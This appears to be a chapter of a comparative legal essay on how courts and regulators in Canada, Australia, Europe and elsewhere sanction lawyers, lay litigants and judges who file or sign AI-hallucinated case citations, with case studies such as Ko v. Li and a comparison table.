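English judges have considered contempt proceedings against lawyers who lied about fake citations, but have so far declined to pursue them. An Ontario judge did pursue contempt proceedings against a lawyer, after initially letting the lawyer off.

### Ko v. Li

On 1 May 2025 Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer with thirty years' experience, argued a motion for Hanna Ko in an estate dispute. Lee's factum (written argument) linked to four cases. Thiele (2026), in *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*, reports that three of them did not exist and that the fourth had decided the opposite of what she claimed. Justice Frederick Myers could not find the cases and asked Lee whether she had used ChatGPT. She said no. He ordered her to show cause why he should not hold her in contempt.

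Lee then wrote that her staff had prepared the factum partly with ChatGPT and that she had failed to check it. She apologised and undertook to take six hours of training. Myers withdrew the show-cause order on condition that she complete the training and not charge Ko for the research, the factum or the hearing. In his reasons, which McCarthy Tétrault's *AI Legal Ethics* (2025) reproduces at length, he held that press coverage had already served most of the purposes of a contempt hearing by denouncing the conduct and warning other lawyers. He added that a finding of contempt might have added "a small fine", and he praised Lee's "immediate and forthright response".

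Lee had not been forthright. She ran her practice alone, had employed no associate since 2020 and no student since the previous summer, and had written the factum herself. The Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers, had opened its own investigation, and its investigator asked which member of staff had used ChatGPT. Lee refused to say until the Law Society reminded her that she was legally obliged to answer. She then admitted that there was no such person, and in September she wrote to Myers to say the same.

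Myers had only Lee's letter to go on, while the investigator could demand names. That difference is a good argument for the English practice of referring nearly everyone to the regulator. If the Law Society had not acted, people would probably still see the first ruling as a model of how to admit a mistake.

On 6 October 2025 Myers ordered Lee to show cause again, this time for lying to him during the first contempt proceeding. Ontario's attorney general took over the prosecution. According to Law Times' *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court*, Myers wrote that he knew of no other case in which a lawyer had admitted deliberately misleading a court in a contempt proceeding about herself. Lee asked him not to make a finding, citing her apology, her cooperation with the Law Society and the lack of harm to anyone in the estate case. Myers worried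 that she did not recognise how serious the matter was.

*Ko v. Li* (2026), a short January ruling by the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, shows how a judge starts a contempt case. Ontario precedent allows three methods when the contempt is committed in front of the court. The judge can accuse the person aloud and deal with the matter more or less at once, order them aloud to return on a set date, or send a letter. Justice Myers sent a letter because nothing was urgent and Lee's admission had also come by letter. There is no indictment, and the matter stays in the civil file under a new title, *His Majesty the King v. Jisuh Lee*.

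The Crown argues that Lee committed contempt twice, first by filing the factum and then by lying about it. The second accusation is straightforward, since she has admitted lying. The first matters much more to other lawyers. The Crown calls her failure to check the citations "indifference akin to recklessness", and if the court agrees, a lawyer in Ontario could be in contempt just for filing a factum without checking it. Under *Ayinde*, a lawyer who honestly believed the cases were real would not be in contempt. Lee's case was still pending in July 2026.

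The Law Society's tribunal finished first, suspending Lee for six months from 17 July 2026 and ordering her to pay the Law Society C$10,000. Lee and the Law Society had jointly proposed the penalty. The tribunal was "concerned" by her reliance on the fake cases but "extremely troubled" by her lies to the court and the regulator (Mach, 2026, *‘Out of character’*). In her favour, it noted that she had taken Ko on as a client through a women's charity and legal aid, and had kept working unpaid when the legal aid stopped.

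Tom Macintosh Zheng, a Toronto lawyer whose company Courtready tracks Canadian cases of this kind, warned in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied* (Mach, 2026) against concluding that misusing AI means a six-month suspension. The tribunal's reasons, published a few days later, support his warning. Thiele thinks six months could still become the starting point for lawyers who mislead a court about AI, and notes that the Law Society rarely imposes a longer suspension short of disbarment.

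### Costs without dishonesty

The first Canadian decision, *Zhang v. Chen* in February 2024, was milder. In a family case in British Columbia, a lawyer filed an application that cited two cases invented by ChatGPT. She withdrew them before the hearing and said she had not known that ChatGPT could make cases up. The other side had spent time looking for the cases and asked Justice Masuhara to make her personally pay special costs, which are higher than ordinary costs.

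Masuhara refused to order special costs against the lawyer. Such an order requires a serious abuse of the judicial system or deliberate dishonesty or malice. Negligence is not enough, according to a summary of the precedent he applied on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. He found her conduct "alarming" but saw no intent to deceive. Instead, he made her personally pay the ordinary costs of the application, which the province's rules allow when a lawyer's neglect or other fault has wasted costs, even without bad faith. The result is close to an English wasted costs order. He also told her to review all her files before that court.

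McCarthy Tétrault's *Landmark Decision about Hallucinated Legal Authorities in BC Signals Caution* (2024) describes another reason for Masuhara's leniency. Parties in British Columbia must prepare books containing copies of the cases they rely on, so someone would have noticed the fakes before the hearing. That safeguard is useful but not reliable. In *Mata*, when Castel asked for copies of the cases, Schwartz supplied texts that ChatGPT had written.

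Myers thought that American judges could sanction lawyers "much more readily" than Canadian ones, partly because courts in the two countries have different roles in regulating lawyers. In Canada, law societies license and discipline them. A Canadian judge who finds a lawyer careless can make the lawyer bear costs and bar the lawyer from billing the client, but has no general equivalent of a Rule 11 penalty payable to the court. To impose a fine, the judge would ordinarily have to find the lawyer in contempt, which is much more serious than a costs order.

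Costs orders over the misuse of AI have grown in Canada. In *Mazaheri v. Law Society of Ontario* (2026), a lawyer seeking to lift his own suspension used AI to write his submissions and affidavits and did not check them. The Law Society's tribunal ordered him to pay C$31,150 in costs. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reported that this was the highest such figure in Canada. The previous record was C$17,550, in an Alberta appeal earlier that year. Because both were costs orders, the amounts depend on how much work the case caused as well as how badly the lawyer behaved.

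Some Canadian courts have gone further with people who have no lawyer. In August 2026 a Nova Scotia court threw out a man's appeal after he blamed AI for his misleading filings. The court considered the case "fundamentally tainted by the appellant's conduct" (Mach, 2026, *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*). As in *Bandla*, the person who lost the case had committed the misconduct himself.

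### Australia leaves it to the regulator

In July 2024 a solicitor in Victoria, whom the judge called Mr Dayal, gave a family court a list of cases, with summaries, that an AI tool in his practice-management software had produced. No one at his firm had checked it. The judge accepted his apology and acknowledged his candour, but in August referred him to the state regulator. The judge said the referral was meant to let the regulator assess his conduct in the public interest, not to punish him.

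The regulator took a year to act. On 19 August 2025 it changed Mr Dayal's practising certificate, according to the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Statement on the 'Mr Dayal' matter* (2025). He may no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and may work only as an employee. Information Age's *First Australian lawyer penalised for AI blunder* adds that he must work under supervision for two years and report to the regulator every quarter. These restrictions are stricter than most fines and take away much of his independence, but unlike a fine they deal directly with the problem, because someone else will now read his work.

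In 2025, judges in two federal migration cases also referred lawyers to regulators. In *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)*, a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare submissions that cited nonexistent decisions and quoted passages that did not appear in the ruling he was challenging. The judge referred him to the regulator in New South Wales. In *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship*, the judge referred a lawyer in Western Australia and made him personally pay the minister's costs. Australian judges can do both because a costs order compensates the opponent, while a referral leaves discipline to the regulator.

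*Director of Public Prosecutions v GR* (2025) had the highest stakes of the Australian cases. Rishi Nathwani, a King's Counsel (a senior barrister), was defending a teenager charged with murder in the Supreme Court of Victoria. Justice James Elliott asked for written submissions, and the prosecution and defence filed joint ones that cited fictitious cases and parliamentary speeches. The corrected version Elliott requested relied on legislation that does not exist, according to Hearsay's *Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI* (2025). In *Lacey*, too, the lawyers' "corrected" brief contained fakes.

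Nathwani took full responsibility and told the judge that the defence team was "deeply sorry and embarrassed". CBS News reported that the errors delayed Elliott's ruling by a day. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Judge rips lawyers for submitting AI-generated blunders in murder trial*, Elliott called the way events had unfolded "unsatisfactory" and stressed that the court must be able to rely on submissions. The press reports mention no penalty for either side.

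The contrast with Dayal is uncomfortable. He gave the court one list containing false citations, admitted it, and lost the right to run a practice. The lawyers in the murder case filed false citations twice and, as far as the reports go, were only criticised by the judge. Both cases arose in Victoria, under the same regulator. Dayal lost that right because a federal court referred him to the regulator, and a Supreme Court judge could have referred the lawyers in the murder case too. Elliott may have thought that a public apology by a King's Counsel was punishment enough, which is how Myers reasoned about Lee before he learned the truth.

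Lawyers Weekly also mentions that a month earlier a judge had ordered the Melbourne firm Massar Briggs Law to pay costs itself over documents with wrong or nonexistent citations.

### Singapore and Israel

Singapore's courts, like England's, can order a lawyer to pay costs wasted through his own failings. In *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (2025), a High Court registrar ordered a lawyer to pay the other side S$800 personally because his submissions cited a case invented by an AI tool. That is less than most American fines, but one fake case in a procedural application wastes only a few hours of the opponent's time.

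In *Nitzan v. Adar BaEmakim Properties*, a 2024 case in an Israeli magistrates' court, Judge Daniel Kirs ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to produce the Supreme Court decisions he had quoted. The lawyer did, but they did not contain the quotations. He did not blame AI, and maintained that he had read the cases and written the "summaries" himself. Kirs considered the lawyer's conduct more serious than misattributing a minority opinion, because he had presented a series of Supreme Court rulings that do not exist. This account comes from Charlotin's online database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. Google's Gemini model wrote the entry's summary, so the finer details may be wrong.

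Kirs referred the lawyer to the legal department of the courts' administration and made the plaintiff pay the defendant 600 shekels in fees. He also let the defendant put questions to a court-appointed expert, a right it had earlier given up, because the lawyer's misconduct was a "special reason" to allow it. Any judge with discretion over procedure could do the same, and the opponent might value this more than a small payment. The drawback, as with striking out a claim, is that the client suffers for the lawyer's misconduct.

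### Where judges have no general power over lawyers

Most of continental Europe and Latin America follows the civil-law tradition, in which judges rely on comprehensive codes and usually have only the powers that a code or statute gives them. A judge there who receives a brief containing fabricated material cannot simply rely on inherent power and has to find an article that applies. Bar associations and disciplinary courts mainly handle the discipline of lawyers.

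A civil-law judge also depends less on the lawyers to state the law. Civil-law courts generally follow the maxim that the court knows the law, so the parties prove the facts and the judge must find the legal rules independently, even if both sides have them wrong. Myers, by contrast, stressed that an Ontario court relies on counsel to state the law accurately. A fake precedent in a German or Dutch brief still wastes time, but the judge would have had to look up the law anyway, and earlier decisions usually bind judges there less strictly than judges in London or New York.

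In civil-law countries, the nearest thing to Rule 11 is often a penalty for abusive litigation. Article 96 of Italy's Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge make the losing party pay for litigating in bad faith or with gross negligence. In March 2025, a party in a Florence trademark case asked for such an order after the other side's lawyer cited nonexistent rulings of Italy's highest civil court. The lawyer said a colleague had found them with ChatGPT. The judges refused because they saw no proof of harm and thought the citations had only been added to support an argument the party had been making all along. Six months later, a judge in Turin applied the article to a claim written with AI and full of irrelevant citations, and ordered modest payments.

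Article 96 penalises the party, not the lawyer. In the Florence case, it would have made the client pay because someone in the lawyer's office had trusted a chatbot. American courts can also make a client bear the consequences of a lawyer's mistake, as happened to Affable, but they can choose whom to punish. Italian judges applying article 96 have no such choice, which is a reason to use it sparingly when only the lawyer is at fault.

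Spanish courts can sanction lawyers directly. In September 2024 the Constitutional Court disciplined a lawyer who had cited and quoted 19 decisions it had never made, in a petition asking it to protect a client's fundamental rights. He blamed a database error but offered no evidence. According to Charlotin, the judges held unanimously that he had breached article 553.1 of the law on the judiciary, which penalises lawyers who fail to show courts due respect. They gave him a formal warning instead of a fine because he had no earlier offences, and reported him to the Barcelona Bar.

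Treating bad citations as disrespect let the Spanish judges avoid a problem that has troubled American judges for three years. They did not need to decide whether the lawyer had used AI, muddled his files or made the cases up himself, because he had a duty to check them whatever their source, and he had not. They could therefore skip the inquiry into his state of mind that occupied most of Castel's opinion in *Mata*. The lawyer received only a warning. Five days earlier, a court in Navarra had dealt with a lawyer whose ChatGPT 3 draft relied on a legal provision that did not exist, and Charlotin's entry for that case lists no penalty.

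Spain's civil procedure code also has a general rule against litigating in bad faith. A judge can fine a party who breaks it between €180 and €6,000, but no more than a third of the value of the claim. If the lawyer seems to be responsible, the judge reports the matter to the bar.

German judges have fewer powers to use against such misuse. In July 2025 a family court in Cologne received a brief whose references were apparently invented by AI. The judge said so in the decision, told the lawyer not to do it again, and pointed out that the federal statute on lawyers forbids them to spread untruths knowingly. He did not fine the lawyer. The regional bar and the disciplinary courts for lawyers enforce that statute, and the word "knowingly" makes it hard to apply to a lawyer who believed the chatbot.

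In two Dutch tax cases from 2024, representatives offered ChatGPT output as evidence, rather than citing fake cases, and the court imposed no sanction. In one, an importer's representative asked ChatGPT for ten cars comparable to a Ferrari 812 Superfast, hoping to show that the car was worth less and so reduce the registration tax. In the other, the representative used ChatGPT's statements to dispute a property valuation without disclosing what he had asked it. The Hague Court of Appeal gave the material no weight, and the taxpayers lost those points. That is a natural response to worthless evidence, and it is enough when the judge catches it. But it gives a representative little reason not to try again, since he is no worse off than if he had submitted nothing.

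Quebec combines civil and common law. Its judges apply a civil code to private disputes but keep much of the authority of common-law judges, and its procedural code lets them compensate a party for the other side's serious breaches of procedure. In August 2026 the Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife C$1,000 because he had cited four nonexistent decisions, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada, in a dispute about dividing their assets. He represented himself, and courts usually show some leniency to people who do. But a lawyer he consulted had told him that the cases did not exist, and he filed them anyway, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000 over use of fake AI-generated court* (2026). An English judge could have considered contempt on those facts.

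The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 states, can refuse to deal with a representative, though it has no bar of its own and cannot fine lawyers or act against their licences. In November 2026 it banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

Judges in civil-law countries often refer the matter to the bar association and impose less punishment themselves than an American judge would, so more depends on the bar. It is hard to tell how much punishment the bars add, because many of them handle complaints privately or publish decisions without names. The public record shows that the Barcelona Bar received the Constitutional Court's report, but not what the bar did in response. Ontario and Victoria published their results, and in both places the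 regulator's penalty was far heavier than anything the judge had initially ordered.

### The countries compared

Published judgments are an uneven sample of what courts do. Courtready counted seven Canadian decisions on AI hallucinations in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026. About 81 per cent concerned people without lawyers, according to InternetUA's *Канадського адвоката оштрафували на $31 000 через вигадані ШІ судові прецеденти* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Law Times' reporting. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a study by CFLP, an Australian research centre on the legal profession, covers 87 Australian cases, of which 68 involved people without lawyers and ten involved lawyers. Cases against lawyers are heavily reported but make up a small part of the total, even in the countries that record them best.

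Countries also differ in what they publish. Canadian and Australian courts put most of their written decisions online in English, in searchable form, while many lower courts in continental Europe publish only a selection. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so it misses cases where the judge ignored a fake citation without mentioning it. The small number of Dutch or German cases therefore does not mean that Dutch or German lawyers check their citations more carefully.

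| Country | Power used | Person reached | State of mind required | Typical result | Regulator's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rule 11, appellate rules, inherent power | Lawyer, sometimes client | Failure to check; bad faith for inherent power in many courts | Fine or fees; suspension or loss of the case for lies and repetition | Receives reports in the worse cases |
| England and Wales | Hamid jurisdiction, wasted costs | Lawyer, supervisor | Breach of duty; negligence for costs | Public criticism and referral | Decides the punishment |
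| Canada (common-law provinces) | Costs rules, contempt | Lawyer, unrepresented litigant | Neglect for costs; lies, possibly recklessness, for contempt | Personal costs | Can investigate unprompted; suspended Lee |
| Quebec | Procedural code | Party | Serious breach of procedure | Modest payment to opponent | None where there is no lawyer |
| Australia | Referral, personal costs | Lawyer or firm | None fixed | Referral, sometimes with costs | Decides the punishment; restricted Dayal |
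| Singapore | Personal costs | Lawyer | Carelessness can be enough | Small payment to opponent | Separate |
| Israel | Referral, costs, procedural concession | Lawyer and client | None stated | Referral and small costs | Courts' administration considers action |
| Spain | Law on the judiciary | Lawyer | Failure to check | Formal warning | Barcelona Bar considers discipline |
| Italy | Article 96 | Party | Bad faith or gross negligence | Nothing, or a modest payment | Separate |
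| Germany | None; criticism in the decision | Lawyer | Knowledge, under the professional rule | Criticism | Decides whether to discipline |
| Netherlands | Weighing of evidence | Party, who loses the point | None | Argument fails | None in these tax cases |

A country's law determines whom a judge can penalize and whether the judge can impose a fine. Italy's article 96 does not let a judge penalize the lawyer. Canadian and Australian judges who want to punish carelessness have no equivalent of the US Rule 11, so they use costs orders, which are limited mainly by the amount of work the mistake caused. Civil-law judges can ignore a fake precedent because they must research the law themselves.

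Judges in England, Ontario and Victoria can all report a lawyer, order costs and start contempt proceedings, so habit explains more of the difference between these common-law courts than their powers do. English judges report lawyers because *Ayinde* set that expectation. Victorian judges have both reported lawyers and ordered costs. In Ontario, Myers at first did neither, because he thought questions of competence and supervision were better left to the Law Society.

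Contempt is the clearest example. The Ontario precedent that Myers followed traces the procedure back through English authorities to a 1765 case, so he and the judges in *Ayinde* had inherited much the same law. Lee's false explanations to Myers were not obviously worse than Rahman's invented account of *YH (Iraq)*, yet she faces a criminal contempt case, while he received a referral and a suspension.

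## Unrepresented litigants and judges

The Law Society of Ontario could suspend Jisuh Lee because she held a licence to practise. An unrepresented litigant, someone who conducts a case without a lawyer, has no licence to suspend and no regulator a judge could refer them to. Wasted costs orders, section 1927 and the Hamid jurisdiction do not apply to them either. When an unrepresented litigant files fake citations, the judge can issue a warning, order them to pay ordinary costs, impose a Rule 11 penalty in US federal courts, strike out the filing or the whole case, or consider contempt. If the person sues repeatedly, the judge can also require them to get permission before starting another claim.

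### Who files the fake citations

Most recorded fake citations come from people whom a regulator cannot discipline. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Charlotin's worldwide database held 1,345 incidents in April 2026, of which 803 involved unrepresented litigants, 509 involved lawyers and 16 involved judges. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 UK entries in October 2026. Lee provisionally attributed 64 to litigants in person (the English term for unrepresented litigants) and 18 to lawyers or their firms, and classed 18 as mixed or unclear (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The 64 include lawyers representing themselves and companies without a lawyer, and the tracker includes suspected and disputed cases as well as proven ones.

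Lay people are also parties to many of the courts' cases, so these shares do not show that they are more careless than lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites research finding that at least one party has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year. In federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019, the figure was 27 per cent.

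Lee's entries follow the same pattern. The employment tribunals account for 24 of them, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax, immigration and benefit appeals, accounts for another 21. Many people appear in these tribunals without a lawyer. The losing side does not normally pay the winner's costs, so the judge usually cannot make even an ordinary costs order against them unless they have behaved unreasonably.

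### From a warning to dismissal

Felicity Harber's 2023 tax appeal shows that a lay person may not know how to check whether a case is real. She was challenging a £3,265 penalty for not telling HMRC, the UK tax authority, about a taxable gain on a property, and she gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly won with similar excuses. All nine were fake. Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal* reports that Judge Anne Redston accepted that Harber had not known this. Harber said that a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied the cases. She also asked how the tribunal could be sure that HMRC's cases were real. Redston answered that HMRC had provided full copies and that anyone could find the judgments on free websites, which Harber had never heard of. The tribunal rejected her appeal on its merits and did not penalise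 her for the fakes, although Redston held that invented cases waste public money and other people's time.

Ten weeks later, an American court was much harsher. News From The States reported that Jonathan Karlen and his fellow defendants owed Molly Kruse, an employee of his website company, more than $311,000 in unpaid wages, interest and legal fees. Karlen appealed without a lawyer. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), the Missouri Court of Appeals found that 22 of the 24 cases in his brief were fictitious, including *Smith v. ABC Corporation* and *Jones v. XYZ Company*. Karlen apologised and said he had hired an online "consultant" who claimed to be a California lawyer and charged less than one per cent of a lawyer's price. The judges held him to the same standard as a lawyer, dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay Kruse $10,000.

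Karlen lost *Kruse* for reasons beyond his use of a chatbot. His brief was also unsigned, had no appendix and gave no proper account of the facts. He had lost in the trial court because he did not respond properly to Kruse's motion for judgment, and the appeal judges thought his claims would have failed even with a correct brief. According to Legal Newsline, the same court has since dismissed another unrepresented litigant's appeal containing AI-invented cases and again awarded $10,000.

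Alim Al-Hamim, a Colorado tenant representing himself in a suit against his landlords, cited eight fake cases in his appeal brief. When the court ordered him to supply copies or explain himself, he admitted using AI and apologised. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC* (2024), Judge Lipinsky wrote that a fine or dismissal would be disproportionate because no Colorado appeals court had ruled on the question before, Al-Hamim had no record of citing fake cases, and the landlords had neither noticed the fakes nor asked for their fees. But the court refused to let him file a corrected brief and warned that it might penalise him or anyone else who cited fake cases in future.

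The litigant still lost his appeal, for a reason unrelated to the fake cases. He told the appeal judges that his allergies had kept him out of his bedroom, but they could not consider this because he had left it out of his original complaint. A lawyer would probably have included it.

Mr Justice Kerr came closer than any other English judge has to contempt proceedings against lay people over a fake case in *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S* (2025). A Danish creditor had registered a judgment against the Olsens in England on the last day before the Danish time limit ran out. The Olsens argued that the judgment had since become unenforceable, and gave Kerr a two-page summary of *Flynn v Breitenbach*, a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision that supposedly said this. At first they insisted that the case was on a free legal database. They said the summary had come from a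 German lawyer, whom they did not name, and Kerr made no finding that AI had written it.

The judge decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to issue a contempt summons against the Olsens. A finding of contempt would have required proof to the criminal standard that they had known the summary was fake, and nobody could force them to say who had supplied it. They were also in their sixties and living on state benefits, had otherwise behaved properly, and would have been entitled to legal aid at public expense.

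Kerr could still penalise the Olsens through costs. They had won the point that mattered, since the creditor could no longer collect, and a successful litigant in person can claim something for the time spent on the case. In *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S (Consequential Matters)* (Kerr, 2025), he refused them any costs for the appeal, partly because of the fake case and partly because their documents were long and repetitive. He assumed that they had not known about the fake but still called it "bad misconduct". Refusing costs seems a sensible answer to the problem of proof, because Kerr did not have to decide what the Olsens knew. It also avoided making them pay money they did not have.

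Lawyers who represent themselves can still be held to an attorney's duties. Kusmin Amarsingh, a licensed Maryland lawyer, sued Frontier Airlines for $15 million after arguments with its gate agents. She represented herself on appeal and filed a brief containing seven cases invented by ChatGPT. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, fined her $1,000 under its rule on frivolous appeals and sent its order to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The court held that she had recklessly disregarded an attorney's duties by not checking that her cases existed, a finding that did not require bad faith. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reported that the court decided her appeal on the merits rather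 than dismissing it as a penalty, and that she lost.

Two days later, in *Dodds v. Bridges*, the Tenth Circuit (2026) only warned a prisoner who had apparently misused AI in his brief. Charlotin's database has a similar pair of cases from May 2025. A Minnesota tax judge referred a county's lawyer to the professional board over a memorandum with one invented case and several misdescribed authorities. The next day a federal court in Utah warned an unrepresented litigant about fabricated citations, although it had already warned that person about misrepresenting the law.

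Warnings remain common. In January 2026 a UK tax tribunal refused HMRC's request to strike out a self-represented taxpayer's appeal despite "inaccurate use of AI" (Allatt, 2026, *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC*). American courts had fined at least 24 unrepresented litigants by March 2026, and more than half of those fines had come since December (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

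### The dispute over access to justice

The argument for letting lay people use AI starts from the price of lawyers. Lou and Shin note that 98 per cent of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013. Strom reports that people use chatbots to summarise their opponents' long arguments, learn court rules and format documents, and that some have won their cases this way. Nobody knows how many have won, because Charlotin counts only the failures and there is no database of successes. The published record may therefore make AI look worse for lay people than it is.

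Fisher Phillips, a firm that defends employers, told Strom that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49 per cent in 2025. Another defence firm, Seyfarth Shaw, found a 69 per cent rise in unrepresented federal housing discrimination suits over the first nine months of that year. A Fisher Phillips partner said employment suits by unrepresented claimants cost 10 to 15 per cent more to defend, because the claimants file more motions, fight harder over evidence and demand larger settlements. A Seyfarth partner said she had received replies to her filings within an hour. Lawyers file motions selectively because their time costs money, a limit that doesn't apply to people using chatbots. UK property lawyers have the same complaint, and Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* adds that the invented law gets mixed up with valid grievances.

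These numbers come from firms whose clients would prefer fewer lawsuits, and a rise in claims is not a harm in itself. Some of the new claimants must have good cases that no lawyer would take. But the figures do support the conclusion that each of these cases costs more to answer, and the defendant can rarely recover the extra cost from someone with no money.

The worst example is a man who has spent years suing over single-character web addresses such as "a.com". He kept citing fake cases after apologising for earlier ones, and in December 2025 a California federal judge ordered him to pay more than $66,000 of the other side's legal fees. That was the largest sanction against an unrepresented litigant in the database when Strom wrote. His appeal brief ran to 456 pages, and he says he is training five other people to sue with AI. AI agents that can file in bulk would make such campaigns even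 easier. Charlotin told Strom that many of the people fined were vexatious litigants anyway, and that the fake citations were often only one factor.

Most people who rely on a fake case are badly placed to catch the error. In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT for free users. GPT-5.1, the newest, from late 2025, invented or misattributed 6.57 per cent of its citations, or about one in fifteen, so a typical brief could easily contain one. A search of a commercial database would expose it, but lay people seldom have access to one, and neither do some lawyers. A lawyer who takes public defence work in Washington State told Cheong and colleagues about relying on a free service from the state bar because Westlaw was too expensive.

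Lou and Shin think the problem starts earlier, with the question. Lay people bury the important fact, leave it out, or begin from a mistaken idea of the law. Lou and Shin cite research in which models given incomplete requests assumed the missing information and answered anyway 41 per cent of the time. In their own small experiment, they reworded law exam questions to resemble lay writing, and all three models did worse. Exam questions are very different from a real eviction case, but Al-Hamim's missing bedroom is the kind of omission they describe. If they are right, better models will help lawyers more than lay people, since lawyers know what to type. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the American cases for Stanford's law school, called it a "scandal" that the tools had failed so many people who could not afford anything else (quoted in Willison, 2025).

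The proposed remedies differ. The Missouri judges wanted one standard for everyone, and pointed out that unrepresented people had won appeals in their court using free case law. Some courts also apply their AI bans and certification requirements to unrepresented litigants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. A bill in New York would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the companies behind them. Liu and colleagues would rather have automated citation checkers, free public access to legal data, and AI guidance for people without lawyers. Lou and Shin ask for tests of how well models handle lay users' questions.

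The New York ban looks like the weakest of these. It would remove AI's help along with its errors, and Karlen's case suggests that people would instead hire cheap human advisers, who might give them AI output anyway, as his did.

The Missouri judges are right that anyone can check whether a case exists. CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, covers much of American law, and the National Archives publishes recent English judgments. Checking whether a real case supports an argument is much harder and takes training that lay people lack. Judges could reasonably require everyone to check that their cases exist, and be forgiving about whether those cases support the argument, provided that the court has told people where to look. Harber had not known this. A notice on the claim form with a link to a free database would cost almost nothing and make a later penalty much fairer.

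Software could do some of this checking too. The best system Liu and colleagues tested reliably spotted cases that do not exist, but it also raised many false alarms. A court could use it to prompt filers to recheck their citations, but not to reject filings automatically.

Without such a measure, honest lay litigants will suffer because of those who misuse AI. In one of the judgments that Lee collected, the court recommends "extreme caution" with any submission in which a litigant in person refers to earlier cases.

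### When the fake is in the judge's order

A lay person who cannot check their own citations also cannot check those in a judge's order. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge refused to reopen the divorce in an order that relied on two fictitious cases. American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, and the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have drafted this one. When the wife appealed, Lynch defended the order with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. In June 2025, the state's Court of Appeals set the order aside, sent the case back to the trial court, and fined Lynch $2,500.

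The losing party in California's dog custody case did not get the remedy that the wife got, because the fakes in his case came from his own lawyer's draft. Both judges made the mistake of signing a lawyer's draft without checking it.

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors. Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of several cases and included quotations that do not appear in them. He withdrew it after a lawyer wrote to him about the errors. Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. He replaced it, and when the state asked for an explanation, he attributed the errors to clerical mistakes and declined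 to say more.

The judges explained themselves in October in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the committee that oversees the courts. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said that staff had released the draft before the usual checks. Judges have been unimpressed when lawyers give similar accounts, and Wingate's first answer resembles the "cosmetic errors" letter in *Ayinde*. But judges face no equivalent of a Rule 11 penalty for the orders they sign.

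The normal way to correct such a ruling is to appeal. That depends on the losing party noticing the fake, having the money to appeal and being allowed to appeal at that stage, and it may change nothing if the result was right for other reasons. Withdrawing the ruling is quicker and cheaper, as Neals showed, but it leaves the judge in control of the record. Wingate's original order disappeared from the public docket, which made it harder to see what had gone wrong.

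Disciplining a federal judge for misusing AI is possible but awkward. Under a 1980 statute, anyone can complain about a judge, and the judges of the region can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. Only Congress can remove a judge. The chief judge may dismiss any complaint directly about the merits of a ruling, which protects judges from complaints by losing parties. A complaint that a judge signed an unchecked AI draft is arguably about diligence rather than the merits, but a chief judge could disagree.

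The US federal courts' administrative office sent judges interim guidance on 31 July 2025, days after both withdrawals. The guidance allowed judges to experiment with AI, warned against delegating decisions to it, and told users to verify its output. The English judiciary's guidance, which dates from December 2023, makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises against using chatbots for legal research. It also recognises that a chatbot may be the only help available to lay litigants. Under the guidance, a judge who suspects that a lay litigant used a chatbot to write a submission may ask what checks they made, and should tell them that they are responsible for what they file.

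Neals already had a policy but had told his staff about it only orally, and the intern broke it, much as the Butler Snow partner broke his firm's. Neals has since put the ban in writing. Wingate's change is likely to do more good. A second clerk now reviews every draft with printed copies of the cited cases attached, which would catch a fake case whether it came from a clerk's chatbot or a lawyer's proposed order.

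## 2026: from judgments to written rules

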